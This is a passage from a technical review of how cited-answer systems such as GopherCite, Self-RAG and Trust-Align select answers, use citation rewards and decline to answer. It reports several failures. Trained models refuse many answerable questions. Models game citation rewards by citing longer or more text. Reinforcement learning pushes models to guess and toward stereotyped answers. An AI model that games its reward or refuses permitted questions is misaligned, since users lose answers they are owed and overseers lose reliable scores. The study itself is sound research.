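| Fine-tuned | Best of 64 | 80.0% (92) | 57.9% (70) |
| Reinforcement learning | Best of 64 (NaturalQuestions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% (86) | 66.9% (81) |

For the fine-tuned model, reranking added 34 acceptable answers on NaturalQuestions (30 points) and 26 on ELI5 (21 points). Reinforcement learning without reranking added 12 on each, or about ten points. The 90% margin on a difference between two rows is roughly ten points, so the reranking gains are well outside it. The reinforcement-learning gains are borderline on either set alone, but chance is unlikely to explain the same gain on both.

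People graded these answers, not the reward model that selected them. The 21-point gain on ELI5 is better evidence that the reward model had learned preferences other people share, because the graders there were not limited to the people whose ratings had trained it.

### Why 64 tries fall short of 100%

Suppose each sampled answer is acceptable with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the scorer always recognises an acceptable answer. The chance of ending up with one is then

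$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.504$, the formula gives 75% for two samples and 88% for three. With 64 samples, the chance of failure is about 3 in $10^{20}$. GopherCite scored 80.0%, which the formula gives for $N = 2.3$. Its reward model, choosing from 64 samples, therefore did about as well as a perfect scorer choosing from two or three independent samples.

One reason is that the samples share errors, because they come from the same model and the same search results. If no page contains the answer, all 64 are likely to fail. For example, if no sample could correctly answer a fifth of the questions, and each had a 63% chance of being right on the rest, the first answer would be right 0.8 × 63% = 50.4% of the time. Even a perfect scorer with unlimited samples could not exceed 80%.

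The scorer also makes mistakes. Imagine instead that every question is equally easy, but that a quarter of the bad answers look exactly as convincing to the reward model as the good ones. With many samples, the chosen answer is good with probability

$$\frac{0.504}{0.504 + 0.25 \times 0.496} \approx 0.80$$

Drawing more samples would not help here either, because they bring in more convincing bad answers along with the good ones.

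Both of these invented cases reproduce GopherCite's two scores, and the truth is presumably a mixture of both cases. To find out how much each contributes, raters would have to judge all 64 candidates for each of the 115 questions, or 7,360 answers. This matters to anyone rebuilding the system because a better reward model can fix the scorer's mistakes but can't help when every candidate is bad.

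### Choosing an answer also meant choosing a page

GopherCite spread its candidates over up to ten pages, so when the reward model picked an answer, it also picked a search result. That may be why reranking added 29.6 points when GopherCite could use the whole web but only 16.5 when limited to Wikipedia. A direct test would compare 64 answers written from one page with 64 spread over ten. If most of the gain came from the choice of page, an outside group could get much of it with less compute by improving its retriever or writing one answer per page.

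### Why reinforcement learning lost its lead

After reinforcement learning, a single answer already has some of the benefit of reranking. But when reranking chose from 64 answers per question on NaturalQuestions, the fine-tuned generator scored 80.0% and the reinforcement-learning generator 74.8%. OpenAI's WebGPT team had seen the same pattern.

Menick and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning made the sampled answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. It also used more ELI5 questions than NaturalQuestions, so it tuned the model towards explanations. By the formula above, going from 60.9% to 74.8% is equivalent to only 1.5 independent samples, compared with 2.3 for the fine-tuned model, which is consistent with the loss of variety. Another possible cause is that the generator had trained against the same reward model that later chose among its answers. Its remaining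 mistakes would tend to be ones that the reward model scores highly.

On ELI5, the reinforcement-learning version stayed ahead at every number of samples that Menick and colleagues tried. But with more samples, raters found fewer of its chosen answers plausible. The reward model may have been picking answers that had strong quotes but did less to address the question, which would explain why the best result used 16 samples.

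The six-question gap on NaturalQuestions and the 11-question gap on ELI5 are both within the margin of error for independent samples. On ELI5, raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned version to the top Reddit reply 41.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best of 64 from the reinforcement-learning version. A group that can generate many samples per question could reasonably skip reinforcement learning, while one that can generate only a single sample has more reason to use it.

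### When the same judge selects and grades

Outside groups lacked DeepMind's paid ratings, so they needed another way to score answers, such as WebGLM's model of forum votes or Self-RAG's reflection tokens. In the simplest approach, Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by the same entailment model that ALCE uses for grading.

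On the full benchmark, citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% on ASQA and from 51.1% to 69.3% on ELI5. Correctness hardly changed. Gao and colleagues warned that the automatic scores might be biased in this case, so they had people check a sample of the answers. The table shows citation recall on that sample.

| | ASQA: people | ASQA: automatic | ELI5: people | ELI5: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
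| One answer | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |

On ASQA, reranking raised scores by 8.6 points when a program judged the answers, but by only 4.6 when people did. The gap was smaller on ELI5, where the gain was 10.2 points with the program and 8.9 with people.

Reranking inflates the score by selecting drafts that the entailment model wrongly accepts. Suppose an answer is one sentence long, all four drafts are unsupported, and the model wrongly accepts 15% of unsupported sentences, which was about its overall error rate on citation recall. If the errors are independent, there is a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) that at least one draft passes. Reranking then selects a draft that passed, and the same model accepts it again at grading. With 64 drafts, a false pass would be almost certain.

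The real improvement shows that an imperfect automatic judge can still be useful for selecting answers, but its own score can't measure how useful it is. A different model or people must grade the selected answers, and a second entailment model is only a partial safeguard if it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

A selector that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of support. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported example above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.50. An ordinary entailment model reached 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53 on one set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, reached 0.91 on those long answers but 0.69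 on the short claims.

The same entailment model was the best scorer on HAGRID's long answers, so length alone did not cause the failure. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against sources, was more consistent, scoring 0.88 on the short claims and 0.85 on the long answers where the ordinary entailment model had failed. Ding and colleagues recommend validating a scorer on the target dataset. For reranking, that means having people judge a few hundred candidates before trusting the scorer to choose among thousands.

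### Turning the citation score into a reward

Reranking makes every user wait while the model generates extra answers. A developer can instead select good answers once, during training, and teach the model to produce similar ones directly.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to imitate cited answers by ChatGPT, then rewarded it using ALCE's own measures. The model gained 0.2 for each reference answer it included, each sentence its citations supported and each useful citation, and lost 0.2 for each reference answer it missed, each unsupported sentence and each bad citation.

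Suppose one sentence cites a supporting passage A and an irrelevant passage B, and the next cites only passage C, which does not support it. The first sentence gets +0.2 and the second −0.2, while citations A, B and C get +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, for a total of −0.2. A "holistic" reward gives the model only the total, at the end of the answer. The fine-grained version attaches each reward to the sentence or citation that earned it, so the model can learn to keep A and drop B.

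The team tried using these rewards in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several candidates for each sentence, a search keeps the most promising partial answers, and the model trains on the best complete answer. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to update the model directly. The table gives ALCE correctness, citation recall and citation precision.

| Model | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
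| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 / 74.7 / 71.0 | 13.5 / 50.9 / 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B after imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 / 74.8 / 68.0 | 12.0 / 49.7 / 45.7 |
| + reinforcement learning | 36.0 / 76.3 / 72.4 | 11.6 / 51.3 / 51.1 |
| + rejection sampling | 40.1 / 76.7 / 74.4 | 11.7 / 58.8 / 55.0 |
| + both | 40.1 / 77.8 / 76.3 | 11.5 / 60.9 / 60.2 |
| + both, holistic reward | 37.3 / 74.9 / 69.4 | 11.2 / 55.6 / 50.6 |

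As in GopherCite, selection helped more than reinforcement learning did, and here the two also worked well together. Fine-grained rewards worked better than holistic ones. The model cited better than ChatGPT on both datasets. The changes were small on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists.

The balance of rewards mattered too. In a separate test with rejection sampling, removing the citation rewards cut citation recall on ASQA from 77.7% to 49.5%. A model rewarded only for its citations can attempt less. Removing the correctness reward improved citations slightly on ASQA, but on QAMPARI it cut the model's recall of correct list entries from 17.5% to 12.6%.

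These gains carry the same risk as ALCE's reranking, because the entailment model that selected the training answers also graded the results. The reinforcement-learning stage used a different, smaller judge, so its contribution is less exposed to this risk. On ExpertQA, which the model had not seen in training, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, compared with 57.0% for ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new questions, although the scoring was again automatic.

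Huang and colleagues also read 30 of the final model's answers. Their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors, 12 of them misreadings of the cited passages. In one misreading, the model listed "Kiske" as one of the singer Michael Kiske's bands, although in the passage it is the title of a solo album.

### Scoring a citation by taking the evidence away

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a reward that needs no outside judge. Like OmniTrace, it checks whether a statement becomes less probable without the cited sentences. It also checks whether the statement stays probable when only those sentences remain. For a statement $r$, a full set of documents $C$ and cited sentences $E$, the reward is

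$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{drop when removed}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{change when kept alone}} = \log \frac{p(r \mid E)}{p(r \mid C \setminus E)}$$

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 with all the documents, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with only those sentences. The reward is log(0.16/0.02), or about 2.1. With a poor citation, the probability might be 0.18 without the cited sentences and 0.03 with only those sentences, for a reward of about −1.8.

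The team applied this to LongCite-8B, an open-weight model already trained to cite sentences in long documents. They sampled ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the highest-scoring one, without changing the answer's text. Average citation F1 over five tasks rose from 73.8 to 77.5. After the model was trained to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, it scored 77.9 without this selection step and 79.1 with it. GPT-4o graded the citations, so the gain cannot come from using the same model to select and grade them.

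LongCite's original training data came from proprietary models. Chuang and colleagues therefore also started from Llama 3.1 8B. They taught it to cite with 11,000 examples, generated by an open method that traces which sentences influenced a statement. Their reward then raised F1 from 65.7 to 71.5. That is lower than LongCite-8B's starting score, but reaching it required neither human labels nor a proprietary teacher model.

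Training with this reward can still teach a model simply to cite more text. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to write longer citations. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby citations to the rejected examples, so that length no longer distinguished the better citation, and F1 rose to 71.5. When they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, F1 fell back to 64.4 and citations grew to almost twice the length.

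### Citation rewards in newer open models

*FineRef* trains 7-billion-parameter models to write a cited answer, label each bad citation as unsupported or irrelevant, and then correct the answer. The rewards come partly from AlignScore, a consistency checker whose design and training data differ from those of ALCE's entailment model. On ASQA, the full method reached a citation F1 of 85.2 and correctness of 43.4%, compared with 80.6 and 40.8% without reinforcement learning. Using separate models for rewards and evaluation makes the citation gain more believable than if the same model had done both, though both models test textual support and may miss the same errors.

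Other studies found less benefit from a citation reward. Shao and colleagues split DR Tulu's reinforcement learning into two runs after step 650, one with a citation reward and one without. The run without it scored slightly higher on average (61.2 against 60.6) and about the same on the scientific literature test, which includes citation quality. Most of the improvement seems to have come from their broader grading criteria, some of which already discouraged citation tricks. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) likewise reports that a citation reward added little to well-designed supervised fine-tuning. A citation reward probably helps most when the model does not yet cite well and no other part of its training addresses citation.

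Developers also have to stop models from collecting reward by citing more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a preference model trained only on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It favoured answers with more citations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) subtracts points for irrelevant citations so that a search agent cannot win by citing every document it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for evidence only if the final answer is correct:

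$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{answer}}\, R_{\text{evidence}}$$

Good citations cannot raise the reward for a wrong answer, because $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 0. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct answer gets a reward between 0.7 and 1, depending on its evidence.

Some tasks don't need a judge. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to find the paper that a passage from a scientific article originally cited. The model searches, reads and selects one paper, and a program checks whether it matches the published citation. This reward takes little compute and is hard to game, but it marks equally good alternative sources as wrong. It also trains the model only to find a source, not to write an answer that the source supports.

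## How much came from declining to answer?

Reranking can still return a bad answer when all 64 candidates are bad, so GopherCite has the option of replying "I don't know". Its headline scores of 80% on NaturalQuestions and 67% on ELI5 don't depend on this option. Menick and colleagues trained the generator always to give a direct answer, and it attempted every question in those tests. They added declining afterwards, as a filter on finished answers, which raised the scores to about 90% and 80% on the questions that GopherCite still attempted. The paper's abstract gives both pairs of figures in consecutive sentences, so readers can easily mistake the lower pair for the scores of a system that skips hard questions.

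### A threshold on the reward model's score

GopherCite's reward model scores each candidate answer for reranking. To decide whether to answer at all, the system compares the winner's score with a fixed threshold $\tau$ and replies "I don't know" if the score is lower. Let $r_i$ be the winning score on question $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if raters find the answer supported and plausible and 0 if they don't. Over $n$ questions,

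$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{quality}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} s_i\,\mathbf{1}[r_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge \tau]}$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system attempts, and quality is the share of attempted answers that raters accept. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage, but it raises quality only if the score helps predict which answers raters will accept.

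Out of 100 NaturalQuestions questions, GopherCite answers 80 well if it attempts them all. If it attempts only 70 and 90% of those answers are good, it gives 63 good answers, so it has withheld 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. For ELI5, the same calculation starts from 67 good answers out of 100.

| Per 100 questions, at 70% coverage | Good answers given | Bad answers given | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
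|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5 | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

On NaturalQuestions, the threshold removes about two thirds of the bad answers, but more than half of the answers it withholds are good. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a bad one $-\lambda$, and "I don't know" 0. Per 100 questions, answering everything is worth $80 - 20\lambda$ and using the threshold is worth $63 - 7\lambda$, so the threshold is better when $\lambda$ exceeds 17/13, or about 1.3. On ELI5 the break-even point is 11/19, or about 0.6, so declining makes sense there even if a bad answer does somewhat less harm than a good answer does good.

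These figures rest on few questions. At 70% coverage, about 80 NaturalQuestions answers and 85 ELI5 answers remain, so the 90% margins are roughly 5.5 and 7 points. The NaturalQuestions result is higher than the 83.5% for the human reference, but the human figure covers every question, with no option to decline. Menick and colleagues left for later work a comparison with people who may also decline to answer.

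They also tried scoring each answer by its likelihood, the probability the generator assigns to it. The reward model's score worked better than the likelihood from either the fine-tuned generator or the reinforcement-learning one. This is not surprising, since likelihood partly measures how predictable the wording is and falls with each added token, while the reward model was trained directly on people's judgements of answers and quotes.

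Some of the human demonstrations OpenAI used to train WebGPT avoided the question, so the model could learn when to do the same. In GopherCite, whoever runs the system sets the threshold for answering and can change it without retraining. But the threshold can't catch a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, and reranking favours such answers.

### Sparrow's choice to show evidence

Glaese and colleagues describe Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence as selective prediction too, although Sparrow answers either way.

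Sparrow agreed with raters about when to show evidence roughly 90% of the time, but some of that agreement probably comes from easy cases. Glaese and colleagues added 100 conversational questions to the test because most of their other questions called for facts. On 7% of turns, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. Raters later changed their minds about some of these turns. Among the rest, Glaese and colleagues found some simple labelling mistakes and some questions, such as medical ones, that Sparrow had rightly declined because answering would break a rule. In other cases every search result was poor, so an answer without evidence ranked highest. GopherCite with a threshold could have said "I don't know" to those questions.

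Sparrow's 78% rate of supported and plausible answers counts only turns on which it showed evidence, so it corresponds to quality at less than full coverage. For four of DeepMind's versions, the next table shows this rate multiplied by the rate of showing evidence, as a percentage of turns that called for evidence.

| Version | Showed evidence | Acceptable when shown | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
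| Prompted Chinchilla, always searches | 100 | 61 | 61 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, chooses whether to search | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Fine-tuned Chinchilla, best of 8 | 91 | 76 | 69 |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8) | 84 | 78 | 66 |

The prompted model chose whether to search or reply directly by comparing how probable a search query and a direct reply were as the next turn. Giving it this choice raised the acceptable share from 61% to 70%, but fewer factual turns ended with acceptable evidence. The fine-tuned version scored two points below Sparrow on the published measure and three points above it on the product. Chance could explain either gap, but ranking by the published measure alone would hide the difference in coverage.

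### Missing evidence and weak answers

A system may decline because its documents don't contain the answer or because the answer it has written looks weak, and GopherCite's threshold doesn't distinguish between the two. The reward model is never given the whole page, so a low score may mean that Google found nothing useful or that the generator misread a good page. Another search could help if evidence is missing, while a misreading calls for another attempt at the answer.

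*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, defines documents as sufficient context if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

The judge does not need the reference answer, so a system can run the test before it answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, labelled 93% of 115 hand-checked cases correctly. An entailment model labelled 83% correctly, even though it was also given the reference answer.

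This label let Joren and colleagues separate search failures from reading failures. Even with sufficient context, the leading models of 2024 usually gave more wrong answers than refusals. With insufficient context, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Some of those questions needed only a yes or no, which a model can get right by chance, and others had answers the model had learned in training.

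A rule that refuses whenever the context is insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. The loss is smaller for a system that has to cite evidence, because a correct answer from memory has no passage to support it. GopherCite's raters should have rejected such an answer.

Retrieval also made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answer some of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text raises a model's confidence, which would be a problem for any system that always retrieves something.

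### ALCE and Self-RAG

ALCE gives no credit for declining to answer. A refusal scores 0 for correctness because it contains none of the reference answers, and 0 for citation recall because it cites nothing. A wrong guess can't score lower on either measure, and a lucky one scores higher. Anyone who tunes a system on ALCE therefore has a reason to make it answer everything.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) adds that ALCE's correctness score rewards answering from memory. The score counts every reference answer, even if it is missing from the retrieved documents, so a model that answers only from those documents can't get full marks when any are missing.

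A question counted as answerable if its five documents supported at least one reference claim. By this test, 610 of 948 ASQA questions were answerable, but only 295 of 1,000 QAMPARI questions and 207 of 1,000 ELI5 questions. The test is rather strict for ELI5, because the documents may support an equally good explanation that differs from the reference answer.

*Self-Rag* can decline to answer by using an optional rule that drops sentences marked as unsupported, but by default weak support only lowers a sentence's score. When Song and colleagues ran the released 7- and 13-billion-parameter models with default settings, both answered all 948 ASQA questions, including the 338 whose documents lacked the answer.

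Abstention does affect Self-RAG's small human evaluation, because its "supported and plausible" score excludes answers that the model marked as irrelevant or unsupported. If the model flagged 10 of 50 answers and annotators accepted 36 of the other 40, the score would be 90%, although only 72% of all the answers had passed. Self-RAG's result is therefore comparable to a point on GopherCite's coverage curve, not to the 80% that GopherCite scored when it answered every question.

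### Training a model to refuse

Song and colleagues also developed Trust-Align, a training method that teaches open-weight models to refuse when the documents lack an answer. They paired about 10,000 training questions from the three ALCE datasets with different mixtures of useful and useless documents to get about 70,000 combinations. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but supported none of the reference claims.

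GPT-4 wrote the good response for each answerable case by combining the reference claims and their citations. For unanswerable cases, the good response was a fixed refusal. The bad responses came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which made errors in about 40,000 cases. Song and colleagues kept roughly the worse half, about 19,000 pairs, and trained models to prefer the good response in each.

They compared the results with FRONT, which trains a model to quote before it answers. The table covers Llama 3 8B trained with each method. The counts are calculated from the published answer rates and refusal scores, and citation F1 combines ALCE's recall and precision.

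| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT: answerable questions refused | 1 of 610 | 0 of 295 | 0 of 207 |
| Trust-Align: answerable questions refused | 194 of 610 | 148 of 295 | 134 of 207 |
| FRONT: unanswerable questions answered | 330 of 338 | 705 of 705 | 788 of 793 |
| Trust-Align: unanswerable questions answered | 119 of 338 | 77 of 705 | 82 of 793 |
| FRONT: citation F1 | 66.1 | 20.4 | 44.7 |
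| Trust-Align: citation F1 | 88.3 | 58.8 | 50.2 |

Trust-Align taught the model to refuse, but the model also wrongly refused about a third of the answerable questions on ASQA, half on QAMPARI and nearly two thirds on ELI5.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B balanced answering and declining differently on ASQA. It attempted 89.0% of the answerable questions, compared with 98.7% when trained with FRONT, but it answered 195 of the 338 unanswerable ones. A developer who dislikes either balance has to retrain the model or add a separate filter.

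The citation scores can mislead because they cover only the questions a model answers. With two worked examples in its prompt and no further training, Llama 3 8B answered 1.5% of the ASQA questions, about 14, and got a citation F1 of 86.5. Despite that score, the system is clearly not nearly as good as Trust-Align.

Song and colleagues removed all the unanswerable questions from Trust-Align's training data, and the resulting Llama 3 8B answered every ASQA question with a citation F1 of 81.4. Without any refusals, then, Trust-Align kept about 15 points of its 22-point lead over FRONT. Teaching the model to refuse added the other seven, though some of those may come from skipping questions that are hard to cite for.

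Refusals were even more common on ExpertQA, which was not in the training data. The published scores imply that about 31% of its questions were answerable. Llama 3.2 3B attempted only 7%, so it must have refused at least three quarters of the answerable ones.

### Whether stronger models decline better

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and found little sign that larger or more capable models were better at declining to answer when they should. Their test draws on 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, while others leave out a necessary fact. One question asks for a dog's dose, giving the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

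Llama 3.1 abstained when it should almost as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary versions they came from. After this training, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell by 24% on average. When one of them, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level or fell. The written reasoning often expressed doubt even though the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models fail to decline unsolvable problems even when their internal states indicate that the problems are unsolvable.

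Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward used in training. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Sparrow showed a related effect in 2022. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where "I don't know" was the right reply, reinforcement learning made the model less likely to abstain and more likely to pick the stereotyped answer. GopherCite avoids this problem by making the decision to abstain outside the generator, so the system can still decline however strongly training pushes the generator to answer.

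Many of the AbstentionBench questions come without documents, so they test a general willingness to decline. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to citing systems, in which the model has documents but they are flawed. They began with questions that top models could answer from the supplied text and planted flaws in them using 176 recipes, such as removing a key fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. Each kind of flaw came in three strengths. A model should still answer when the flaw is mild, but refuse when it is moderate or severe.

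Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, correctly refusing to answer in 73.0% of the cases where it should have. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw, and many models named "missing information" whatever the flaw was.

Unnecessary refusals were again common. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). AbstentionBench had found few unnecessary refusals. RefusalBench may have found more because its instructions gave models a list of refusal codes to choose from.

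Older open-weight models had low rates of correct refusal. Going from 1 to 32 billion parameters raised OLMo 2's rate only from 5.1% to 19.3%, and no size of Qwen 1.5 reached 17%. Training on preferred and rejected answers helped more, giving the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 a rate 3.4 times as high as supervised fine-tuning alone did. Trust-Align also found that small models can learn to refuse, but neither study found a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

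### Coverage curves from open models

Trust-Align gives each model a single operating point. A coverage curve like GopherCite's requires a score that ranks answers from most to least reliable. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't provide a good one, because many answers get the same score and a threshold can't separate them. When Muhamed and colleagues tried this, more than 73% of replies came with the maximum confidence, although only 40% to 69% were right.

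Joren and colleagues built a better score from two signals. For Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct, which gave an estimated probability of being right. A second, smaller model judged whether the context was sufficient. A logistic regression then combined the two:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 \cdot \text{confidence} + w_2 \cdot \text{sufficient})}}$$

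Here $\text{sufficient}$ is 1 or 0, and the method learns the weights from examples. The system declines when the estimated risk is too high. It can decline because the evidence is missing, the answer looks weak, or both are somewhat doubtful. It can also answer from memory when the context is insufficient but the model's confidence is high.

The sufficiency label raised Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 points over confidence alone at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than five points near 70% coverage, the coverage that Menick and colleagues reported for GopherCite. On MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the label added nothing, and its regression weight was zero.

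Gemma's curve is probably the closest open equivalent of GopherCite's, but Joren and colleagues measured whether short answers were correct and did not require the model to cite anything. It is unclear whether anyone has published a curve for an open system that cites evidence, showing how many answers people find supported and plausible at each level of coverage.

A group that already has human ratings of every answer could plot the pass rate against the share of questions answered with little extra work. It would sort the answers by the system's own score and calculate the pass rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Self-RAG already produces a score that could be used for this, the probability of its "fully supported" token, and annotators mostly agreed with its support labels.
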